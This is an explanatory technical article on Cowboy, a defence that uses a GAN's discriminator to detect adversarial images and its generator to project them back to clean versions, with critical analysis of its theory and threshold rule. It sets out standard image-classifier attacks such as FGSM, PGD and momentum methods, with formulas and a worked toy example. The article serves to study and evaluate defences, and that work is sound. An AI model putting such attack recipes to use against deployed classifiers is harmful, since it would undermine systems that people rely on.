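# Using a GAN's discriminator to detect adversarial images and its generator to clean them

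## What is this defence, and what does it assume?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixels and returns a label such as "panda" or "7", and the change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018) proposes a defence called Cowboy, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained together on a collection of images. The generator learns to produce new images of the same kind, and the discriminator learns to rate how real an image looks. Cowboy scores each incoming image with the discriminator and treats a low score as a sign of tampering. The generator then produces the closest match it can to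 the incoming image, and the classifier labels that match instead of the original.

### Adversarial examples and their size

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define an adversarial image using two classifiers, a machine and a human annotator. Altering the original image changes the machine's label but not the human's. Random noise rarely has this effect. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that classifiers get adversarial examples wrong far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

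A grey image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be written as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The perturbation is the list of differences between the altered image and the original, and its size can be measured with different norms. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single difference, ignoring sign. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $L_2$ norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white makes both norms 1. The first change is therefore larger under $L_2$ and the second is larger under $L_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance perfectly matches human perception.

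The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the stated norm. How large a given ε is depends on the pixel scale. Kurakin and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255 and keep ε at 16 or below in most of their experiments, which is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Santhanam and Grnarova rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so the same ε is half as large a share of it.

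The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, and $J$ the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the true label little probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

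A toy classifier multiplies an image's four pixels by the weights (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1) and adds up the results. A positive sum means "cat" and a negative one "dog". For the image $x$ = (0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5), the sum is 0.10 − 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the classifier correctly labels it "cat". The loss rises as the sum falls, so the signs of its gradient with respect to the pixels are (−, +, −, +). The attack moves each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign. The attacked image is (0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6), which lowers the sum to −0.02 and changes the label to "dog".

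A shift of 0.1 per pixel is large, but a smaller shift is enough in a larger image. The sum moves by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight, here 0.1 × 4 × 0.175 = 0.07. With 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, a shift of only 0.001 per pixel moves the sum by 0.137, about twice as far. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

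Later attacks refine this one. The basic iterative method (BIM), due to Kurakin and colleagues, repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the pixels to within ε of the original after each step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), adds random starting points within the permitted range. It remains the standard benchmark attack in recent work such as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The momentum iterative method (MIM), from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), uses a running sum of earlier gradients to direct each step, which makes the result more likely to fool other classifiers too. The virtual adversarial method (VAM) looks for the perturbation, within an $L_2$ limit, that most changes the classifier's output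 probabilities, without using the true label. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error by minimising the perturbation's size plus a penalty for failing to cause one.

Santhanam and Grnarova tested Cowboy against all of these except Carlini-Wagner. This is a notable gap, because Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa ranked it among the most powerful attacks of the time and included it in their tests in *Defense-GAN* (2018). VAM is an odd choice because it is not intended to cause misclassification, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues devised the underlying perturbation for use in training, to make a model's output change more smoothly as its input changes (*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, 2015). Even the other attacks can fail, so a batch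 of attacked images usually includes some that the classifier still labels correctly.

The attack code came from CleverHans, another such library. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, explain that shared code matters because high accuracy under attack may mean either a robust classifier or just a weak implementation of the attack.

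### The two networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs by comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Competition improves both sides until the counterfeits are indistinguishable from real money.

The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a short vector of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. Different codes give different images, and the set of all images that $G$ can produce is its range. The discriminator $D$ takes any image $x$ and returns a score $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real collection and not from $G$. Training pits them against each other over one quantity:

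$$V = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{real images } x} \log D(x) \;+\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{latent codes } z} \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

The first term averages over real images and is largest when $D$ scores them near 1. The second averages over random latent codes and is largest when $D$ scores the images generated from them near 0. If $D$ scores real images at 0.9 and generated ones at 0.1, the total (with natural logarithms) is about −0.21. If $D$ cannot tell them apart and scores both at 0.5, the total falls to −1.39. Training alternates between updating $D$ on a batch of real and generated images to raise this total and updating $G$ on a batch of latent codes to lower it.

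In theory, GAN training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and $D$ returns one half everywhere, so its output could not reveal tampering. In practice, training is not guaranteed to reach this point. When the generator and discriminator are both neural networks, the problem lacks the convex structure that classical convergence results need, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Cowboy needs a discriminator from practical training that has not reached the theoretical endpoint.

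### One image through the pipeline

Suppose someone perturbs a handwritten 7 with FGSM so that a digit classifier labels it 3. The image then goes to a system that runs Cowboy.

1. The discriminator scores the image. Say the score is 0.2.
2. The system compares the score with a fixed threshold, say 0.5. An image that scores above the threshold would go to the classifier as it is. This one falls below, so the system treats it as adversarial.
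3. The system projects the image onto the generator's range. It draws a random latent code, generates the corresponding image, measures how far that image is from the input, and adjusts the code by gradient descent to bring the two closer. Santhanam and Grnarova run 5,000 such steps, and their objective also favours generated images that the discriminator scores highly.
4. The classifier labels the generated image. If all has gone well, that image is a clean 7 in roughly the same handwriting, without the perturbation, and the label is "7".

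The weights of all three networks stay fixed throughout. The search changes only the latent code.

Neither the GAN nor the classifier is trained on adversarial examples. This is the method's main selling point, because a defence trained on particular attacks may not work against new ones, and because an operator can add Cowboy to a classifier already in use. However, the detector needs a threshold before it can make a decision, and setting it requires adversarial examples. Santhanam and Grnarova suggest attacking the classifier with any one method, such as FGSM, and using the average discriminator score of the attacked images as the threshold. They argue that the choice of attack matters little, since if two attacks produce images in the same region of image space, those images would get similar scores.

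Several groups had tried related ideas in the preceding year. *MagNet* (2017), by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, paired a detector with a cleaner, both built from autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. The detector rejected the most suspicious images, and the cleaner handled the rest. APE-GAN, from Shen and colleagues in July 2017, trained a generator to remove perturbations, so it needed adversarial images for training. *PixelDefend* (2017), by Song, Nowozin and colleagues, moved perturbed images back towards the training distribution using a model that assigns a probability to every image. Defense-GAN then replaced MagNet's autoencoder with a search over a GAN's latent codes. It had no detector and projected every input. Cowboy followed within days of the published version of Defense-GAN and added the discriminator, using it both to detect adversarial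 images and to guide the search. Santhanam and Grnarova knew of no earlier work that had used an unmodified discriminator this way.

### Who is attacking

An oblivious attacker attacks the classifier without taking the defence into account, but may still know a great deal about the classifier. When *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information for Characterizing Adversarial* (2018) applies the term to MagNet, the attacker has all the classifier's parameters but doesn't know that MagNet protects it. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack against it. Against Cowboy, this attacker would look for a perturbation that keeps the discriminator's score high, or one that remains after projection.

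The more common terms, white-box and black-box, don't make this distinction clear. Santhanam and Grnarova call an attack white-box when the attacker has the classifier's weights and gradients, while Samangouei and colleagues use the word for an attacker who also has the details of the defence. "Adaptive" has more than one meaning too. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018) apply it to an attacker who can't look inside a model but can send it chosen queries, and who need not know of any defence. Santhanam and Grnarova aimed their attacks only at the classifier, so all their results concern oblivious attackers.

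### The assumption underneath

A 784-pixel image can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. Handwritten digits are thought to occupy a thin region called the data manifold. Cowboy assumes that adversarial images lie off this manifold and that the GAN has learned where the manifold is.

Santhanam and Grnarova argue that leaving the manifold fools a classifier because a classifier learns only the surfaces that separate one class from another, not where the data stop. They trained a small classifier on points from two round clouds centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), and it gave confident answers in regions where it had never had any data. On this view, an adversarial example is a point that someone has nudged into such a region, so one should expect the classifier to give a confident but meaningless answer.

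The claim about attacks and the claim about the GAN can be wrong independently, and better training can fix only the GAN.

Even a perfect GAN, with a discriminator that scores high on the data manifold and low elsewhere and a generator whose range covers the manifold exactly, would not stop an attacker who turns one natural-looking 7 into another that the classifier gets wrong. The discriminator would score the image as real, and projection would return it almost unchanged. Such an image still counts as an adversarial example, since the definition requires only a small change and a wrong label. The claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold therefore rests on empirical evidence. Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution, regardless of the attack or classifier. This is decent evidence about standard attacks,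 which are not designed to stay near the data, but much weaker evidence about attacks that are.

Even if every adversarial image lies off the manifold, the defence can fail if the generator's range doesn't cover all legitimate images. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training can collapse many latent codes onto the same image, leaving too little variety to cover the data. If the range contains no 7 with a crossbar, projection will replace a crossed 7 with something else, possibly another digit.

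Santhanam and Grnarova need the discriminator to score real images close to 1 and adversarial versions of them far lower. Training gives some reason to expect high scores around real images, because low ones would raise the discriminator's loss. For the low scores, they argue that adversarial examples lie outside the manifold, and that the manifold lies inside the high-scoring region. But if that region is larger than the manifold, an adversarial image can lie outside the manifold and still score high. The region can be larger because the discriminator is itself a classifier, and it too extends its classifications into regions without data. When Santhanam and Grnarova trained a GAN on two such clouds of points, its discriminator gave high scores to places that held neither real nor generated samples. They acknowledge the problem and rely on the measured scores of attacked images as evidence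 for the defence.

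## What does a discriminator's score measure?

The score compares how often images like the input occur among real images with how often they occur among generated ones. An image that is rare among real images can still score close to 1 if the generator produces it much more rarely. In theory, a low score means that an image resembles the generator's mistakes, so it can reveal tampering only if attacked images also resemble those mistakes.

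### The optimal discriminator

A probability density measures how much probability lies around a point, per unit of volume. Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the density of real images at the point $x$, and $p_g(x)$ the density of images from the generator. For a fixed generator, the total that the discriminator's training tries to maximise is an integral over the whole of image space:

$$V = \int \left[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \,\right] dx$$

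Goodfellow and colleagues worked out which discriminator makes this total largest. They let $D$ take any value at any point, regardless of its values elsewhere, so it is enough to maximise the bracket at each point separately. At a single point, write $a$ for the density of real images, $b$ for the density of generated ones and $y$ for the score. The bracket becomes $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$, and its slope with respect to $y$ is

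$$\frac{a}{y} - \frac{b}{1-y}$$

The slope is zero when $a(1-y) = by$, which gives $y = a/(a+b)$. It is positive for smaller $y$ and negative for larger $y$, so this is the maximum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an image $x$ comes from the real collection or the generator. By Bayes' rule, $D^*(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is real. If the density at $x$ is 0.9 for real images and 0.1 for generated ones, the score is 0.9. If the two densities are equal, the score is 0.5, however large or small they are. If they are $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-15}$, $x$ is far from all data, but the score is 0.999 because real images are still a thousand times more common there than generated ones.

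Cowboy has to determine whether an image belongs with the real data, which this ratio doesn't measure. The density of real images would be more useful, but it can also mislead. In *On the Connection of Generative Models and Discriminative Models for Anomaly Detection*, Pang and Li (2022) fitted a density to points that formed a dense region and a sparse one. They found two places with the same density, although one was right next to normal points and the other was clearly an outlier. A threshold low enough to accept the sparse region also accepted many outliers around the dense one, and a higher threshold rejected the whole sparse region.

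### Scores away from the data

Where both densities are zero, the bracket is zero whatever the score, so the score there doesn't affect the total. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. A real network still returns a number, which depends on its architecture, starting weights and training images. So the result that a perfect generator leaves the discriminator at one half applies only where there are data. The formula doesn't determine the score in the rest of image space, where most altered images would lie if Cowboy's assumption about the data manifold is right.

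Where the densities are tiny but not zero, even the optimal discriminator can be confidently wrong. Take the two round clouds of points that Santhanam and Grnarova used, centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3) with variance 1. Suppose that a generator has learned them almost correctly but has placed them slightly too close together, at (2.5, 2.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). On the diagonal through the centres, near the upper cloud and beyond it, the optimal score at the point $(t, t)$ works out as

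$$D^*(t,t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t - 2.75)}}$$

| Point | Position | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | midway between the clouds | 0.06 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | centre of the generated cloud | 0.44 |
| (3, 3) | centre of the real cloud | 0.56 |
| (10, 10) | almost ten standard deviations from the nearest real centre | 0.999 |

Beyond the real cloud both densities shrink towards zero, but the generated one shrinks faster because its centre is farther away. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the centre of the real data and accept a point where real samples almost never appear. So even a perfectly trained discriminator can give the high scores that Santhanam and Grnarova saw in empty regions.

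In a trained network, the score also depends partly on chance. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) trained four GANs independently on the same round cloud of points in the plane, then trained each discriminator for another 10,000 steps so that it would converge. The four discriminators had different boundaries between high and low scores, and none of the boundaries enclosed the cloud.

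Choi and colleagues also tested discriminators on images, using Wasserstein GANs. The discriminator in these GANs, usually called the critic, can return any number instead of one between 0 and 1, but it is still trained to rate real images above generated ones. They measured detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance, here in percent, that the detector rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50. On images of pure Gaussian noise, a single critic had an AUROC of only 0.8 after training on MNIST and 0 after training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing thumbnails. Both critics therefore rated the noise image as more real than the real image in almost every comparison. Yet the MNIST critic reached 93.9 on noise with uniformly drawn pixel values, and a critic trained on CIFAR-10,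 a set of small colour photographs, reached 100 on both kinds of noise. These results are what one would expect if training doesn't determine the critic's scores for images far from the training data.

### Cowboy's two claims

Cowboy's detector relies on the claims that real images score close to 1 and that images altered by common attack methods score far lower. It raises false alarms if real images score low and misses attacks if altered images score high.

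In arguing that low scores on real images would raise the discriminator's loss, Santhanam and Grnarova consider only the half of the loss that comes from real images. Where real and generated images are equally common, a score of 0.95 adds −log 0.95 to the loss for a real image and −log 0.05 for a generated one, for a total of 3.05, while a score of 0.5 adds only 1.39 for the pair. A high score therefore minimizes the loss only where generated images are rare compared with real ones.

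An optimal discriminator can give all real images high scores only if the generator's output rarely falls where real images occur. If $D^*(x)$ is at least 0.95 at some point, then $p_g(x)$ is at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ there. If this holds everywhere real images occur, at most 5.3% of the generator's output can fall in that region. In Santhanam and Grnarova's experiments, real images mostly scored high, but some from CIFAR-10 scored low. Many of these contained patches and unnatural artefacts, so the discriminator may have been reacting to features that generated images also have.

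Theory gives less support to the claim about attacked images. If an attacked image lies where real images never occur, the optimal score is 0 as long as the generator sometimes produces such images. If it never does, the formula doesn't determine the score. The claim therefore depends on whether the generator's flaws look like adversarial perturbations. This is plausible because an imperfect generator can leave faint textures that real images lack, as FGSM does. But Santhanam and Grnarova didn't compare the two, and they make the claim only for common attack methods like the ones they tried.

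### Can a discriminator detect anomalies anyway?

Anomaly detection means picking out unusual inputs with a system trained mainly or only on normal ones. Cowboy's detector does this, treating attacked images as the anomalies. In July 2017, answering a question about using GANs for anomaly detection, Ian Goodfellow warned that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things". It learns to tell real data specifically from the generator's output, so he thought it would help only if that output could be made to resemble the expected anomalies.

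Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, quote this answer and report tests that partly support it. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on seven clusters of points in the plane and flagged any point whose critic score fell outside the range of scores for the training data. The results looked promising, but when they trained another on the MNIST digits 1 to 9, its critic failed to separate zeros from the other digits. They suspect that the images' 784 dimensions caused the failure. The generator was more useful. They trained an extra network to find a latent code for each image, and treated a poor match between the image and its reconstruction as a sign of an anomaly. With this method, the area under the precision-recall curve for zeros was 97%, where 100% is perfect.

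However, a zero among other digits has an unfamiliar shape, while an attacked 7 has a familiar shape with a faint pattern on top. A discriminator could miss the zero and still catch the attacked 7, so this failure doesn't refute Cowboy. But it makes it unsafe to assume that every unusual image will get a low score.

Discriminators have done better in other tests. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2018) used the discriminator's raw output to detect anomalies in CIFAR-10, with one class of photographs as normal and the other nine as anomalies. An ordinary GAN achieved an average AUROC of 64.7, slightly better than the 61.5 of an autoencoder and the 61.3 of a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data. This is clearly better than guessing, which would score 50, but far too weak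 for a security filter.

Wang and colleagues also explain why a discriminator might work as a detector for part of its training. Early on, the generator's images are close to random noise, and the discriminator learns a loose boundary far from the data. The boundary tightens as the generated images become more like real ones. If training goes on long enough, the two become indistinguishable and the discriminator's performance declines. On this account, detection depends on when training stops, and Wang and colleagues used a small held-out set to decide when to stop.

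**Finite data.** The result that a discriminator ends up at one half assumes that it faces the full distribution of real images. In practice it sees a finite training set, and Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, argue that this changes the outcome. They analyse a Wasserstein critic under a 1-Lipschitz constraint, which means that the difference between the scores of two images can't exceed the distance between the images. Suppose the training images are $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Han and colleagues prove that, at any point $x$ the generator can produce, the optimal critic is

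$$D^*(x) = \max_i \left[\, D^*(x_i) - \lVert x - x_i \rVert \,\right]$$

Training pushes the critic to score generated images as low as possible, but the constraint stops its score from dropping by more than 1 per unit of distance from any training image. Suppose two training images score 5 and 4. A generated image at distance 2 from the first and 0.5 from the second scores 3.5, the larger of 5 − 2 and 4 − 0.5. At distances of 12 and 10, it scores −6. The score therefore falls with distance from the training data, which makes it suitable for a detector.

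But the theorem covers only images that the generator can produce. Han and colleagues say that the scores of images that are neither in the training set nor producible by the generator don't affect the objective. The proof also concerns Wasserstein critics, while Cowboy uses an ordinary GAN without the Wasserstein constraint. Han and colleagues say only that a similar principle should apply to other types of GAN.

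Small perturbations pose a further difficulty because, under the constraint, a perturbation can lower an image's score by no more than its own size. A new, clean 7 may differ from every 7 in the training set by more than that, so the critic could score it below an attacked copy of a training image. Han and colleagues found something similar inside a trained discriminator, which responded differently to training images and normal test images, a sign of overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned that training a discriminator to its optimum on finite data would cause overfitting.

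Independently trained discriminators behave alike near the data and differ elsewhere, so their disagreement can help detect inputs far from the data. Choi and colleagues measured this disagreement by the variance of the discriminators' scores. On two-dimensional data, the variance was low in a region around the data and high outside it, a separation that no single discriminator had achieved. For images of Gaussian noise, they report that the AUROC rose from about 0 to 100 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Some of the results on these two datasets may be copying errors, because all eight Fashion-MNIST results for the ensemble, and most of the MNIST ones, are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a different detector, based on a variational autoencoder. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem, but they are mixed. The ensemble was better than a single critic at detecting photographs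 of faces (74.4 against 57.2) but worse at detecting house numbers from the SVHN dataset (62.3 against 68.3).

Han and colleagues trained three generators and three discriminators together in random pairs, and averaged the anomaly scores of all nine combinations. With the strongest of their four base models, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.1 to 86.8. Each anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with a comparison of the discriminator's internal responses to an image and to its reconstruction, but leaves out the discriminator's final output. The gain shows that a discriminator contains useful information about anomalies, but it doesn't show that this information is present in the final score, which is the only discriminator output Cowboy uses for detection.

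**Generators that make abnormal images.** One remedy for the problem Goodfellow warned about is to change what the discriminator trains against. In the ideal case, part of the generator's output follows the same distribution as the anomalies. The optimal discriminator is then also the best possible detector for a given rate of false alarms, according to *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018). Nobody knows that distribution in advance, so other methods use substitutes.

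*Fence GAN* (Ngo, Winarto and colleagues, 2019) trains the generator to surround the data. An ordinary generator tries to raise its images' scores as high as possible. Fence GAN's generator aims for a fixed intermediate score, 0.1 in the MNIST experiments, because images with that score should lie at the edge of the data. Another term in its loss spreads the images along the edge so they don't gather at one spot. In a test on a round cluster of two-dimensional points, an ordinary GAN's boundary failed to surround the data. Fence GAN's boundary enclosed the data tightly, but only with well-chosen settings. With poor ones, the generated points bunched together or stayed too far from the data. On MNIST, with each digit in turn as the anomaly, Fence GAN beat the other methods tested on nine of the ten digits.

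Wang and colleagues penalise their generator for assigning high density to real images, which keeps it from converging on them. This penalty alone raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 64.7 to just 65.7. Combining several discriminators trained this way, with their scores rescaled to a common range, raised it to 68.7.

Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection*, leave the generator its usual task but give the discriminator random noise as additional fake data. Their discriminator also receives a latent code. Leaving that aside, if the noise has density $t(x)$, the optimal score becomes

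$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + t(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Adding uniform noise to the discriminator's negative examples would correct the ratio directly. At the point where the data density is $10^{-12}$ and the generator's is $10^{-15}$, noise with density 1 would lower the score from 0.999 to about $10^{-12}$. This is hard to achieve in training, because the discriminator could learn to reject random static without ever being trained on a digit with a faint perturbation. *Novelty Detection with GAN* likewise calls uniform sampling inefficient in very high dimensions. Adding attacked images to the training data would target the right region, but Cowboy would then lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't need them.

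### One GAN for two jobs

Cowboy uses its generator to replace attacked images with clean ones, so ideally the generator would reproduce the distribution of real images exactly. The discriminator would then score every real image at 0.5 because it couldn't distinguish real images from generated ones, and its contribution to the cleaning search would be constant. A better detector instead requires a generator that keeps producing images just outside the distribution of real images. The modified generators of Ngo and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are designed to do this, so they would presumably be poor at cleaning.

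Santhanam and Grnarova tracked detection and cleaning throughout GAN training, using SVHN images attacked with FGSM. The classifier's accuracy on cleaned images tended to rise with training, though unevenly. The average discriminator scores of real and attacked images already differed early in training. The researchers concluded that detection depends less on the GAN's quality than cleaning does. Another possible explanation, based on the theory, is that a crude generator makes the discriminator's task easy. The experiment isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, because it covers one dataset and one attack, and training stopped well before the distributions of generated and real images would match.

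The conflict may also be milder in practice than the formula suggests, because the formula depends on densities, while cleaning depends on distances. If real images lie on a thin surface in image space, generated images can lie on another surface very close to it without touching it. Every generated image might then be almost identical to a real one, which is good enough for cleaning, yet an optimal discriminator could still separate the two perfectly. But an attacked image would probably lie on neither surface, where the formula doesn't determine the discriminator's score.

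An operator could avoid the conflict by keeping the discriminator from early in training and the generator from late in training, or by training one GAN for detection and another for cleaning. Cowboy takes both networks from the same GAN.

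## Do adversarial images score lower, and can a threshold separate them?

In Santhanam and Grnarova's experiments, attacked images tended to score lower than real ones for every dataset and attack tested. But the experiments don't show how well a threshold separates the two groups. A detector has to classify each image individually, and two groups of scores can have clearly different averages but still overlap so much that any threshold would misclassify many images.

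### Cowboy's detection experiment

Santhanam and Grnarova used the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN datasets. Their GANs followed DCGAN, a 2015 design that builds both networks from layers of small filters that slide across the image. They trained the GANs for 2,000 steps on the two greyscale datasets and 40,000 on the two colour ones, without tuning or the usual techniques for stabilising a GAN. They then attacked a simple classifier with FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM and VAM, and recorded the discriminator's scores for real and attacked images.

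Violin plots show the scores for each group of images as a shape that is wider where more images have that score. Attacked images tended to score lower than unaltered ones in every setting, and attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more tended to produce lower scores. On SVHN, for example, the classifier correctly labelled 87% of unaltered images, 67% of those attacked with VAM and 13% of those attacked with PGD.

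This pattern would help a defender, because the attacks that go undetected would mostly be the weaker ones. But the pattern is a difference between attack methods, and may not appear among images from a single attack. The plots don't separate the attacked images that fool the classifier from those it still labels correctly, so they don't show whether the harmful ones score lower. Perturbation size could also explain the pattern, since larger perturbations usually do more damage and are easier to detect. The main text doesn't give the perturbation budgets, so a reader can't check this.

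The experiment also lacks a comparison with random noise of the same size. Without one, it's unclear whether the discriminator responds specifically to adversarial perturbations or to any added texture. If it responds to any texture, it would also flag non-adversarial photographs that are grainy or heavily compressed. Some real CIFAR-10 images with artefacts scored low, which suggests this could happen.

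Santhanam and Grnarova call the discriminator an effective detector, but they report neither the share of attacked images it catches nor the share of real images it wrongly flags. They also don't give a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which would plot one share against the other as the threshold changes. They didn't try an attack designed to keep the discriminator's score high. The gap they found early in GAN training is only between average scores, so it doesn't show how much the scores of real and attacked images overlap.

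### How Cowboy sets its threshold

Cowboy's threshold is the average discriminator score of a sample of attacked images. Santhanam and Grnarova define adversarial samples for this purpose as those that lower accuracy by at least 20%, a figure they chose arbitrarily. This criterion presumably applies to the attack as a whole, since a single image can't lower accuracy by 20%.

This rule is weak because its threshold lies in the middle of the attacked images' scores. If those scores spread evenly around their average, half of the attacked images score above the threshold and pass as real, no matter how much higher the real images score. A better discriminator would raise fewer false alarms under this rule but still miss half of the attacks.

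The rule does better if most attacked images score near zero and a few score high. If nine attacked images score 0.01 and a tenth scores 0.9, the average is 0.099 and the rule catches nine of the ten. If nine score 0.5 and the tenth scores 0.01, the average is 0.451 and the rule catches only one. Santhanam and Grnarova don't report how the rule performed on their own scores.

Their finding about damaging attacks also weakens their argument that the choice of attack matters little. If PGD images score lower than VAM images, a threshold based on PGD will be lower than one based on VAM, so it will miss more VAM images.

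They suggest a variant that raises the threshold. Taking the highest attacked score would catch every image in the sample, but one outlier could push the threshold far too high. A power mean, which they call an $L^p$ average, lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. For $N$ attacked images with scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$, it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 0.40 at $p=1$, 0.54 at $p=2$ and 0.81 at $p=10$, approaching 0.9 as $p$ grows. The paper's formula divides by $p$ instead of $N$, which is probably a slip. At $p=1$ it would give the sum of the scores, which exceeds 1 with enough images, so the detector would flag everything. Santhanam and Grnarova don't recommend a value of $p$ or report testing one.

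### What a threshold costs

An invented example shows how the two kinds of error trade off. It uses the discriminator's raw scores, before the final step that converts them to values between 0 and 1. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 2 for real images and 0 for attacked ones. The AUROC is 92%, which looks like a good detector. The last column of the table assumes that one input in 1,000 is an attack.

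| Threshold | Attacks caught | Real images flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 37% | 1% | 3.6% |
| 0 (average attacked score, Cowboy's rule) | 50% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 1 (halfway) | 84% | 16% | 0.5% |
| 2 (average real score) | 97.7% | 50% | 0.2% |

Cowboy's rule flags only 2.3% of real images, but real images far outnumber attacks. Among 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, the rule catches 50 attacks and flags about 2,270 real images, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Even at the strictest threshold in the table, which misses almost two thirds of the attacks, more than 96% of the alarms are false.

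How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged images. If a person must check each one, the system is close to useless. Cowboy instead sends them to the generator for cleaning, and the classifier may still label a real image correctly after cleaning. A missed attack goes to the classifier without cleaning. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses the same routing with a different detector and cleaner.

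Cowboy's detector is useful only if it spares real images from damage during cleaning or saves time. Otherwise, the best threshold would flag every image, which Defense-GAN in effect does by projecting every input. Santhanam and Grnarova don't report the classifier's accuracy on real images after cleaning, so we don't know how false alarms affect it.

A detector can also rank images well and still have a badly placed threshold. *REALIS* (2026), for example, compares detectors on a related task, telling AI-generated images from real ones, at the default threshold of 0.5. On its hardest images, the detector LASTED had an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the generated images, because it scored nearly all images of both kinds below the threshold. Another detector, EFFORT, flagged 52–59% of the real images as generated. A different threshold could help LASTED a good deal,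 but it would have to be found, and the right value may change with the kind of image.

### A threshold set from clean images

An operator can set the threshold using only real images, without needing attacked ones. Smutny (2025) did this in the recent experiment closest to Cowboy's detector. The aim was to screen training images collected from the internet, a few of which someone may have "poisoned" by altering or mislabelling them so that a model trained on them misbehaves.

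Smutny trained a separate GAN for each of the ten MNIST digits, using 1,000 images of that digit, and kept only the discriminators. Each discriminator's threshold was its average score on a separate set of unperturbed images of the same digit. Each test used 2,000 images, half of them perturbed, and Smutny cites an FGSM tool for the perturbations. The discriminators missed a smaller share of the perturbed images as ε increased, and all ten missed none at an ε of about 0.2 or 0.3. With the threshold left at a raw score of 0, they detected few, if any, perturbed images until ε reached 0.1.

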